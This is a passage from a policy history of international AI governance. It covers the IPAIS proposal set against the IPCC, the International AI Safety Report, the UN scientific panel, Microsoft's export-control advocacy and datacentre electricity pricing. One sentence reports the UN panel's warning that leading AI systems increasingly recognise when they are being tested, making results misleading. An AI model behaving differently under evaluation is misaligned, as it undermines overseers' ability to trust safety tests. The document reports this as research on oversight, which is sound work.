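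Microsoft hoped national regulators would use the same terms and document templates, so that a company could write one description of its testing and submit it in several countries. Formal standards could have done this too, but agreeing on them takes a long time. Microsoft wanted the OECD's framework to develop quickly, while the EU and the United States were still working out the details of their rules, because governments find it much harder to adapt existing rules. It also saw the framework as a possible step towards mutual recognition. The EU's AI Act already allows foreign organisations to certify that AI systems comply with it, if their country has an agreement with the EU.

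The weakness is that companies write the reports about themselves, and nobody checks the reports against what the companies actually do. Readers can compare the reports and notice what is missing, which they could not do with the code alone, but a company with poor practices can decline to report. Microsoft expected the code and the framework to improve over time, particularly on testing, where it thought the science was unsettled.

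In 2024 Microsoft wanted the framework to help align the EU's AI Act with President Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer can still prepare one set of documents for the G7 code and the EU, but in the United States it now also has to consider state laws in California and New York.

### Customer checks and warnings between governments

The matching scheme depended on the United States more than on any other country, because most of the leading developers and the largest cloud companies are American. The reporting duty in Biden's order was the American version of the developer's notice. When it lapsed, the US government lost half of the information it would have exchanged with its partners.

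The provider's half was less advanced. To support customer checks, Microsoft cited a Commerce Department proposal to make American cloud companies verify their customers. The document in its footnote dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its title is about malicious cyber activity. Biden's order had asked the department for a version aimed at AI training, but that instruction ended with the order. The older proposal did not depend on the order, but a rule aimed at hackers would not necessarily show a government who was training which AI models. Microsoft acknowledged that customer checks needed careful design because customers care about privacy and governments worry about sovereignty and national competitiveness.

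In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism through which their countries would notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to VOA, which cites Reuters. The mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, and warnings still depended on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides also wanted to share ways of testing advanced systems. The mechanism would include China, the country most obviously missing from the network of safety institutes. However, it would apply only after something had gone wrong, whereas Microsoft wanted governments to hear about a model before its developer started training it.

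## The Suleyman and Schmidt proposal for a scientific panel

Microsoft's 2024 plan relied on experts who would report regularly on what AI can do and how to measure it. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had proposed a body for that job seven months earlier, in a Financial Times article of 19 October 2023. They offered it as a practical result for the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host.

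### The panel on paper

In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Suleyman and Schmidt argued that politicians did not know enough about AI to regulate it well. They considered calls to "just regulate" as simplistic as calls to press on. Their proposed International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would tell governments which models existed, what each could do, what risks it carried, and who was using it and where. It would also estimate where the technology might be in three years.

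Computer scientists and other researchers would run the panel, with no political appointees or diplomats. They would gather existing evidence but would not do fundamental research or propose policies. Suleyman and Schmidt expected this narrow role to keep the panel cheap and impartial, because a body that did either would acquire interests to defend.

The Carnegie Endowment published a fuller version on 27 October, signed by Suleyman, Schmidt and five others: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) limited the panel to safety and security and left other AI questions to other bodies.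 Its experts would come from companies, universities, governments and civil society around the world.

The signatories wanted stable funding that would leave the panel free to reach its own conclusions, but they did not say who would provide it. They listed funding, international support and the panel's governance among the questions for further discussion. Neither text explains who would choose the experts, which is probably the most important thing to know about a panel that depends on being trusted.

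The most original part of the proposal was its plan for getting information from companies, which do much of the most advanced work on AI. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to give them a trusted body to report to before any law required it. Companies would have had no duty to share anything, and if one refused full access, the panel would collect everything already public instead. The Carnegie version included a promise to protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

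The panel would have no regulatory powers, and at first it would only establish facts. It could still shape how companies everywhere report on their models, help produce new benchmarks where none existed, and track both policy and technical solutions. The signatories hoped it might "pave the way for further cooperation". They expected it to work beside the safety institutes, which would do research directly, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

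Suleyman and Bremmer followed in December 2023 with an essay for the International Monetary Fund on principles for AI governance more broadly.

### How the IPCC produces a report

Suleyman and Schmidt described the IPCC as a hub that independently gathers climate science. This is accurate but leaves out the role of governments. In Microsoft's 2024 book, the climate researchers Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona explain that the UN created the IPCC in 1988 as an intergovernmental body partly because countries such as the United States wanted some control over its assessments.

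Government delegates meet in a plenary, where each country has one vote. They approve the budget and elect 34 scientists to a Bureau that manages the scientific work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it. A report goes through these steps:

1. Experts whom governments and the Bureau have nominated draft an outline, and the plenary approves it.
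2. Governments, and to a lesser extent the Bureau, nominate authors. The selection considers their expertise and the balance of gender, region and discipline.
3. Each chapter has two or three coordinating lead authors and 10 to 20 lead authors. They gather the research, most of it peer-reviewed, and write a first draft.
4. Outside experts review the draft. Almost anyone with some expertise can apply to take part.
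5. The authors rewrite the chapters, and governments comment on the second draft.
6. The authors finish the report, and a smaller group of them writes a Summary for Policymakers of 35 to 50 pages.
7. Government delegates approve the summary sentence by sentence, usually by consensus.

Two review editors for each chapter make sure that the authors deal with the comments. The latest report on impacts cites 34,000 articles, and its authors answered 62,000 comments. An assessment can take up to four years to write, and new rounds appear every five to seven years. The special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested in 2015, still took until 2018.

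The IPCC has a small budget for work on this scale, about $8.5 million a year. A secretariat of 14 runs the organisation, and the authors are unpaid. Most of them write in their spare time, and Liverman and Sokona list burn-out among the IPCC's main problems. The IPCC received only about $2.5 million in contributions in 2022, and at that rate its reserve of about $20 million would last a little over three years.

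Most of the political trouble occurs in the last step. Some governments send comments that clearly aim to limit the conclusions, and some object to any discussion of fairness as unscientific. Scientists occasionally tone down their findings before any government asks them to. Countries also make side deals to get their candidates elected to the Bureau.

Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary that their own delegates have accepted line by line. The 1.5°C report concluded that the world would have to halve emissions by 2030 for a good chance of staying below that level, and the EU and the United States later set targets to cut emissions by roughly half. The IPCC's findings also inform negotiations under the UN climate convention, which the first IPCC report did much to bring about. IPAIS would have had no such treaty to inform.

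### Which steps the AI panel would copy

Suleyman and Schmidt did not go through the IPCC's procedure step by step, so some of the entries below are inferences from what they wrote about independence.

| IPCC step | What IPAIS would do |
|---|---|
| Governments approve the outline | Drop it, probably. The proposal itself fixes the subject as safety and security |
| Governments nominate most authors | Copy the international spread of experts, and leave the method of choosing them open |
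| Authors assess published research | Copy it, and add information that companies share voluntarily |
| Outside experts review the draft | Not mentioned, though a scientific body would need some version of it |
| Governments review the draft | Drop it, to avoid entanglement with politics |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | Drop it, for the same reason |
| Findings go to treaty negotiations | Replace it with advice to national governments and to any international talks |

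IPAIS would therefore have copied the IPCC's role for scientists but dropped most of its role for governments. The names reflect this difference, since IPCC begins with "intergovernmental" and IPAIS with "international". Dropping government approval would save months and prevent delegates from weakening awkward sentences, but it would also remove the step at which China, the United States and Saudi Arabia all accept the same account of the facts.

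Governments could have kept a smaller role, choosing the panel's questions each year, such as whether current models help novices make biological weapons, and leaving the answers to the scientists. This would have tied the panel's work to decisions that governments face, although a government could still have kept an embarrassing question off the list.

### Where AI differs from the climate

AI changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable of roughly six years between reports. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Over six years, even the slower rate would make those tasks about 1,250 times longer. The trend may not last that long, but a report on the IPCC's cycle would still mostly describe systems that people had stopped using. With annual reports,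 the tasks would still become three to eight times longer between editions at these rates.

Producing a report faster requires cutting something, most likely part of the review. Liverman and Sokona describe calls for the IPCC to publish shorter reports and more frequent updates, so the proposers could reasonably have argued that AI needs only a lighter version of the process. The main loss would be that a review with a few hundred comments would miss errors that one with 62,000 would catch.

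Evidence about AI is also much harder to get than evidence about climate change. Scientists on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have tracked the rise of carbon dioxide for decades without needing oil companies' cooperation. With AI, only the developer knows what its unreleased model can do, what data it used and what its tests found. Liverman and Sokona ask whether the most important knowledge about AI is in the open, peer-reviewed literature, and how a panel could use secrets from companies or defence ministries without creating conflicts of interest or security risks.

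The IPCC avoids part of this difficulty by adding up emissions by industry, without assessing how much each oil company is responsible for. An AI panel could hardly do the same, because one company's model may have a dangerous ability that its rivals' models lack, and an industry average would hide it.

Suppose four companies show the panel confidential test results, and one company's model has given real help with a biological weapon. If the panel names the company, the others may stop sharing. If it writes only that one of four leading models failed, governments will not know which one to worry about. Either way, outside scientists cannot check the claim. The panel could warn the company's government in private, but it would then be doing an inspector's job. The Carnegie version promised to protect intellectual property, which suggests that companies would usually have stayed anonymous.

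Voluntary sharing also distorts the evidence. If three of five companies publish reassuring tests and the other two publish nothing, every published test will look reassuring. The panel could counter this by listing which companies it asked and which declined. This would need no legal power and would fit the proposers' hope of creating expectations about what companies share.

The shortage of settled science is a weaker objection, because climate science was also less certain when the IPCC began. Its 1990 report stressed many uncertainties, while its latest concludes that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming. The IPCC also helped to define shared terms and directed researchers to gaps in knowledge. IPAIS might have done the same for AI, especially by developing benchmarks.

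However, climate scientists study the same atmosphere from one report to the next, so their evidence accumulates, whereas a careful study of GPT-4 may reveal little about a model released three years later. The UN panel also warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests, which may make the results misleading. If tests become less reliable, more testing won't necessarily make a panel more certain.

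### Who would write the reports

The experts' commercial interests are a more serious problem than the proposers admitted. They said the panel would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of research and policy, but an expert who works for an AI company has a conflict whatever the panel does. Two of the seven signatories, Suleyman at Inflection and Amodei at Anthropic, ran companies whose models IPAIS would have assessed.

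Critics of the IPCC have complained that it chooses too few authors from the private sector. An AI panel would have the opposite problem, since many of the people who know how to train the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them. The panel would need their expertise, but with too many of them it would seem to be judging its own work. A sensible compromise would let company staff explain methods but exclude them from work on findings about their employers' models. The Carnegie version calls for analysis free of "commercial bias" but does not explain how to achieve it.

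### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked the idea after Schmidt endorsed it at a forum there. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel argues that the IPCC emphasises risks and plays down uncertainties and good news. He thinks international bodies push scientists towards an artificial consensus and marginalise sceptics. He concludes that an IPCC for AI would be a "historic mistake" because innovation matters so much to progress.

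His colleague Jessica Melugin objects to global regulation, which she thinks rarely achieves its goals and gives up too many benefits. Her objection is easier to answer because Suleyman and Schmidt had ruled out giving the panel regulatory powers or having it propose policy. They also presented it as a way to avoid rushing into "over-regulation". A government might use the panel's findings to justify a bad law, but it could pass one without them.

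Broughel's argument concerns the panel's findings, and the proposers' answer to it is weaker. They promised a broad membership, independence from politics and an account of what the world does and does not know about AI, but these do not stop a group of experts from thinking alike. A panel on AI safety may also attract people who already worry about AI safety, and its name encourages them to look for dangers.

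The IPCC's record gives Broughel less support than he suggests. His statement does not cite any specific exaggerated finding, and Liverman and Sokona describe pressure from governments that want milder conclusions. But reformers within climate science have also proposed putting less emphasis on consensus. A consensus rule can exclude a disputed warning as easily as disputed good news. An AI panel would do better to publish the range of expert opinion, with the reasons for each view, wherever the evidence is thin.

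The industry was also divided. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said the same day that companies calling for AI regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He was speaking about rules for research and development, which IPAIS could not have made. His suspicion still applies in a milder form, because a panel that depends on what companies choose to show it will partly share their view of AI.

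### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, which Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped to influence, agreed on a scientific report about the safety of advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. According to the UK government, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026.

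*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks. Like IPAIS, the report concentrates on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. According to Inside Privacy, it makes no specific policy recommendations. However, it gives technical advice on managing risk, such as combining several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

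More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but these advisers do not approve the text line by line. This is close to the balance the proposers wanted, in which scientists write and governments are involved enough to pay attention. The contributors disagree with each other on important questions, and they include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who criticized Microsoft's licensing plan. This gives some protection against the groupthink that Broughel feared.

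The report depends on Britain more than an international panel ideally would. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat works inside Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Britain also chose which countries to invite to the summit. A government that disliked that choice could ignore the report, however good the science is.

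### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a body with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, by adopting a resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and write one report a year, plus short briefs when they see fit. The reports should be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", which is also the IPCC's principle.

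The resolution addresses some conflicts of interest that the IPAIS proposal did not resolve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must continue to disclose them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

Countries disagreed over how independent members of the UN's AI panel should be from governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies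 at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

By February 2026 agreement had broken down over the choice of members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The UN had selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the selection "nontransparent" and said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The complaint about selection is the stronger of the two, because the panel has no authority over AI.

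The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Three other members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, also contributed to the International AI Safety Report. This overlap should help the two bodies avoid accidentally contradicting each other, but it means their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

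The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report has 386 references, including a few duplicates, while the latest IPCC report on impacts drew on 34,000 articles. The panel will consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas the IPCC does so before. A full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

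Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). No member has to endorse every point. The panel also listed subjects on which it could not reach confident conclusions. For example, it does not know whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Broughel would presumably still dislike the panel's warnings about catastrophic risks, even though the panel acknowledged its uncertainties.

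The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Governments that act now will have too little evidence, but if they wait for more, they may act too late. Suleyman and Schmidt had argued mainly for learning before regulating, but the two later bodies have reason to doubt that this is always possible.

The UN panel covers more subjects than IPAIS would have, including education, culture, human rights and the environment. Unlike the IPAIS proposal, the resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks. That boundary would have been awkward for a panel devoted to safety and security, since the same model may help both a terrorist and an army.

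Funding and staffing have led to further compromises. The UN relies on voluntary contributions to fund the panel, and the first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Publishing the donors' names makes their influence easier to spot, but the panel still lacks the stable funding that the Carnegie version requested. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The office still coordinates the secretariat, but the people who edit the panel's reports belong to the UN University and answer to the panel on content, which limits the office's influence on the text.

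### What governments adopted

| Feature | IPAIS proposal | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety and security of AI | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Experts | International and from several sectors, with selection left open | More than 100, under Bengio | 40, whom the General Assembly appoints |
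| Governments' role | Not defined, but small | Nominate advisers | Appoint members and hear updates |
| Approval of the text | Experts, by implication | Experts | Experts |
| Research | Existing evidence, plus help with new benchmarks | Existing evidence | Existing evidence |
| Frequency | Regular, with no fixed interval | Roughly yearly so far | Yearly, with shorter briefs |
| Rules or policy proposals | None | No specific policy recommendations | Non-prescriptive reports |
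| Funding | Stable and independent, with no named payer | British government commission | Voluntary and public contributions |
| Company information | Voluntary reporting to the panel, or public sources | No power to demand it | No power to demand it |

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel together adopted most of what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. Both leave the text to experts, rely on existing evidence and publish far more often than the IPCC. The report is closer to the proposal in subject, while the panel has broader international standing. Neither has become the trusted recipient of company information that the proposal described.

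The UN resolution does not require companies to provide anything. Members may consult outside experts informally, so a company could brief them. For the most advanced models, the preliminary report cites material published by the developers, including Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview and the risk policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is the proposal's fallback, which was to collect public information. It works well when companies publish a lot, but they still decide what the panel can read.

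Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed, because it tests models with their developers' cooperation. Housing the report's secretariat there may help its authors understand these tests, but doesn't entitle them to publish a company's confidential results. IPAIS was meant to gain access through trust, but that access has gone mainly to government testers, who can also use security clearances and secure computers.

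The UN panel's preliminary report calls for a lasting forum where developers, governments and scientists can talk, and suggests the UN as one possible host. However, American companies and their computers dominate the field, and the United States voted against the panel's membership. Governments may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. By then the panel will have had time to publish at most one full report.

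## The move to national competition and infrastructure

The United States voted against the UN panel's membership in February 2026. Microsoft's requests to governments had changed more than a year earlier, and were now mostly for electricity, building permits, skilled workers and freedom to export. In its 2025 documents, Microsoft describes a race between the United States and China. In those of early 2026, it tries to persuade communities to accept the datacentres that the race requires.

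### Eighty billion dollars

Brad Smith published Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Donald Trump returned to the White House. He called AI "the electricity of our age" and wanted the new administration to support American research and infrastructure, train workers to use AI, and help American companies sell it to allies.

He also said that Microsoft was on course to invest about $80 billion in AI datacentres in its 2025 fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States. GeekWire noted that the fiscal year had begun the previous July and that Microsoft had already reported $20 billion of capital spending for its first quarter. At that rate, its capital spending would total $80 billion over the year. The planned $80 billion is roughly sixty times what CERN spends in a year. Microsoft's capital spending later rose to almost $35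 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025.

Smith wanted more funding for basic research at the National Science Foundation and universities, and a national strategy for teaching people to use AI. He did not ask for large subsidies, since so much private money was available. Otherwise he mainly wanted the government to stay out of the way, and he warned against slowing the country's companies with "heavy-handed regulations".

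Here Smith may have been thinking mainly of limits on selling chips abroad, because in the next sentence he asked for a pragmatic export control policy "instead". He said nothing for or against licences, though he had proposed a licensing law in 2023. He still hoped that Trump would build on the G7's work on AI, but as a selling point, since foreign customers might trust American products more if the democracies cooperated on rules. In June 2023 Smith had wanted the G7's code to commit governments to licensing.

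### The diffusion rule

Ten days after the essay, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* Close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits. Many friendly countries, including India, Switzerland and Israel, could buy only a limited number of chips. China, Russia and other rivals could buy none.

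Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) explained that the rule was meant to limit China's access to the technology. Caps on friendly countries serve this purpose indirectly, because a Chinese company that cannot buy chips can ask a firm elsewhere to buy them and send them on, or rent time in a foreign datacentre.

On 27 February, in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, Smith asked Trump to change the rule. He praised Vice President JD Vance, who had recently called for lighter regulation at an AI summit in Paris. He listed nine countries that he thought the rule had wrongly put in the second tier: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. He wrote that customers there worried about whether they could buy enough computing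 power in future, and would turn to China if they couldn't.

Poland was his main example. He had just joined Prime Minister Donald Tusk in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's datacentres. The project would use electrical generators made in Indiana, so the rule also threatened the American exports that Trump was urging Europe to buy.

Smith wanted to drop the rule's second tier and caps but keep its requirement that advanced chips go only to secure, certified datacentres whose operators prevent diversion to China. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to enforce it. This requirement is the closest that Microsoft's 2025 documents come to the datacentre licence of 2023, but it would protect chips in other countries, and a regulator would not learn from it what American developers were training.

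The division also suited Microsoft. Security standards are less of a burden for large operators, as they would have been under the datacentre licence, while a cap affects those with the biggest plans. Smith's argument may still be right, but he was asking the government to keep the part of the rule that Microsoft could meet most easily.

### The testimony of May 2025

Smith repeated these requests to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing about winning the "AI race". The other companies on the panel were OpenAI, the chip maker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

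In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) built his case on the history of what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computer chips, which change nearly every part of an economy. He argued that the countries that gain most from such a technology are those that adopt it fastest and most widely, which may not include the country that invented it. More than 700 million people still have no electricity at home, though Edison made a light bulb work in 1878. AI therefore needs affordable infrastructure and skilled users as well as good models.

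Smith again divided the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. In 2023 he had used these layers to explain to legislators which company should bear which legal duty. In 2025 he used them to explain where the government should help, because investment in one layer creates demand in the others. He also wanted a bigger power grid to supply AI with more electricity, after calling in 2023 for safety brakes in case AI damaged the grid.

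His requests on power were mostly about procedure. Federal permits often require reviews by several agencies over several years, and he wanted fixed timelines, standard processes and one lead agency for each project. He also recommended an existing federal and state programme for modernising the grid. These changes would cost little, but faster permits would not increase the supply of equipment, and Microsoft acknowledged in 2026 that transformer shortages were also delaying grid upgrades.

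Smith thought the shortage of skilled workers might be the biggest obstacle. He estimated that the country would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over ten years. He suggested directing existing apprenticeship money to regions with large AI projects and offering tax incentives for training. He also wanted high schools to bring back shop classes.

He asked for more research funding for the National Science Foundation and universities, and pointed to China's growing research budget. He also wanted the government to open its own data for training AI, which he said would help start-ups and academics compete. They would benefit, but free data is most useful to companies that already have the chips to train on it, so it may do less for competition than he suggested.

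To spread the use of AI, Smith asked for a national goal of making AI training available to every American, and suggested that Congress let schools use existing federal funds for it. He also wanted government agencies to use more AI themselves. He cited a six-week trial at the Texas transportation department, where participants estimated that they saved an average of 12 hours a week on routine tasks. The true figure may be much lower, because the participants estimated their own savings and Smith did not mention a comparison group.

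Throughout his testimony, Smith described China as a competitor in research, data and, above all, exports. He claimed that the Chinese government was beginning to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build datacentres there, but he expected China to struggle to match American private investment. He did not present Chinese AI models as a danger in themselves, and he listed the Chinese developer DeepSeek beside Google and Anthropic among the companies whose models make up the industry's middle layer.

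Five days after the hearing, and two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, dropping the security standards that Smith wanted to keep along with the caps.

### The testimony beside the blueprint

The table compares the testimony with Smith's 2023 blueprint.

| Subject | Blueprint, May 2023 | Testimony, May 2025 |
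|---|---|---|
| Licences for models | Yes, for highly capable models | No |
| New regulator | Yes | No |
| Licences for datacentres | Yes | No, only security standards for datacentres that receive exported chips |
| Notice of large training runs | Yes, in advance | No |
| International body | No, only general cooperation between countries with shared goals | No, only partnerships with allies to spread American AI |
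| Safety brakes | Yes, for AI that controls critical infrastructure | No |
| Government purchasing | Agencies should buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers that follow the NIST framework | Agencies should use more AI |
| University research | Shared national computing resource, open to allied countries | More research funding and better access to federal data and computing |
| Electricity and building permits | No requests | Faster permits and a larger grid |

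In his 2025 testimony, Smith did not ask for any of the new powers over AI developers that he had wanted in 2023, and he did not mention licensing for AI. He used the word "regulators" once, when he said that governments have critical roles as both regulators and users of AI. The international row shows less change than one might expect because neither the testimony nor the 2023 blueprint named an international body. Smith first suggested agencies like ICAO a month after he published the blueprint.

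The documents' different purposes explain some of the contrast. The blueprint was a white paper of about forty pages on governing AI, while the testimony was nine pages for a committee that wanted to hear about competition. The omission of a subject from the testimony does not necessarily mean that the witness had changed his mind about it.

Smith's May 2025 testimony is more fairly compared with his Senate testimony of September 2023, when he recommended a licensing regime under an independent body and asked Congress to prioritize AI safety and security. The 2023 committee wanted to regulate AI, while the 2025 committee wanted to win the AI race. Smith supported each committee's general direction, so neither testimony reliably shows what Microsoft would have asked for without an audience. However, he wrote the January 2025 essay on his own initiative, and it has the same priorities as the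 May testimony.

### Why Microsoft wants to export more

Smith's case against the caps has several steps, which he spread over the three documents of 2025:

1. Countries that build their economies on one supplier's AI will probably continue to use it, because their datacentres, software and workers all depend on it.
2. The supplier that arrives first therefore has a lasting advantage.
3. This has happened before. American and European companies set the early standards for telephone networks, but Huawei improved its products and the Chinese government subsidised its sales. Many countries adopted Huawei's equipment, and by 2020 Washington was worried about the security of their networks.
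4. China has begun to do the same with AI.
5. American companies currently have better technology and more private capital, so they can win these markets if their own government lets them.
6. A cap on chips makes customers doubt the future supply, and they look for another supplier before the cap actually stops a purchase.

Smith concluded that the government should control how securely companies keep the chips abroad and stop limiting how many they may send.

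His history of electricity does little to support this argument. It suggests that Poland would gain from adopting AI quickly, whoever sold it, and that the United States would gain from adopting it at home. The case for exports depends on the first step, that customers find it hard to switch. This is probably true of datacentres full of one company's chips, but it is much less true of AI models, since many applications can switch between developers' models with modest work.

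The comparison with Huawei is also weaker in one respect, because Huawei could make as much equipment as its customers wanted, while Smith himself described the chips that China was offering as scarce. Supporters of controls can reply that a country that receives fewer American chips has no large Chinese supply to turn to, at least for some years. Smith would answer that American companies should use those years to win the customers, before China makes more chips.

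Their more important reply is that security standards can fail, and a cap on chips limits the damage when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose a country hosts 500,000 advanced chips under good standards and smugglers still divert 3 per cent of them. At 10^15 operations a second each, those 15,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 77 days. If the country had only 50,000 chips, roughly the rule's basic allowance for a second-tier country up to 2027, the same 3 per cent would be 1,500 chips, and the run would take more than two years.

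Large American cloud companies could apply for an approved status that let them go well beyond that allowance. They could then place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing capacity in any one second-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in total outside the closest allies, provided that at least half stayed in the United States. If spending is a fair guide to capacity, Microsoft's limit for one country would have been 7 per cent of its $80 billion, or $5.6 billion. That is eight times the planned expansion in Poland, so the rule would hardly have stopped that project. The overall limit might have mattered more to a company that wanted to grow quickly in many of these countries at once.

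Supporters of the rule also want the most advanced training to happen where the American government has authority over it. Even if Microsoft owned the chips in a Gulf state, the host government would control the land, the electricity and the police. Anthropic, which had more to fear from Chinese AI developers than from slower chip exports, publicly backed the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that second-tier countries could buy without review.

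Smith had a good point about which countries the rule capped. Switzerland and Poland are much less likely to pass chips to China than some other second-tier countries, and treating them alike angered friends for little extra security. This is a reason to sort countries better, but it doesn't show that a cap on chips is useless where customs checks are weak or a government is close to Beijing. Four of the nine countries on his list (Singapore, India, Israel and the UAE) have since joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which suggests that Washington now treats them more like partners.

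### Promises to other governments

Smith said in the testimony that the export strategy depends on foreign governments' trust. He wrote that countries would use American AI only if they had confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access" to it.

He had made promises about this in Brussels on 30 April 2025, when many European politicians feared that Trump might use American technology as a weapon in disputes over trade or Ukraine. He said Microsoft would go to court against any government that ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, put a board of European nationals in charge of its European datacentres, and increase its datacentre capacity in Europe by 40 per cent over two years.

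These promises are useful against an unlawful order but not against a lawful one, because Microsoft is an American company and would have to obey American courts if it lost. They also depend on having time to sue. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the Fable 5 directive, so customers abroad lost the model before any judge could have considered the matter. A board in Europe and a backup in Switzerland would help mainly in a long dispute.

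Smith continued to make the case for exports in July 2025 at CSIS, a Washington think tank on whose board he sits, at an event that borrowed the title of his January essay. According to CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), the host asked what would make an American offer attractive to the world, and especially to poorer countries. Microsoft's answer had been to build infrastructure abroad. In January Smith had cited plans to spend more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years, and a partnership to build infrastructure in Kenya with G42, an AI company partly owned by a UAE sovereign wealth fund.

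The Fable directive damaged this offer more than the diffusion rule had, because customers can plan around a published cap but not around an unexpected order. In July 2026, after abrupt export-control moves against both Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith: the US regulates AI with no clear rules*). He had spent much of 2025 asking for fewer export limits, and now he was asking the government to specify what the limits were.

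### Who pays for the electricity

Datacentres also met resistance at home. Residential electricity prices had risen in dozens of states, and some people blamed AI. On 13 January 2026 Smith announced a plan for the communities around Microsoft's American datacentres. In Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), he made five promises:

1. Microsoft will pay its own way, so that its datacentres do not raise residents' electricity prices.
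2. It will use less water and replace more than it uses.
3. It will create jobs for residents.
4. It will add to the local tax base.
5. It will pay for AI training and support local nonprofits.

The promise on electricity is the most important. The International Energy Agency expects American datacentres to use 640 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, up from 200, an increase equal to about 50 gigawatts of constant demand. Smith rejected the argument that the public should help pay for the extra electricity because AI will benefit everyone. He thought this would be unfair and politically unrealistic when technology companies were so profitable.

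Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the full cost of supplying it with electricity. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines and a substation for a datacentre that uses a fifth of the area's electricity. If all customers share the cost in proportion to their use, the datacentre pays $100 million and everyone else pays $400 million. Microsoft supports a separate rate in Wisconsin for "Very Large Customers", who would pay the whole cost.

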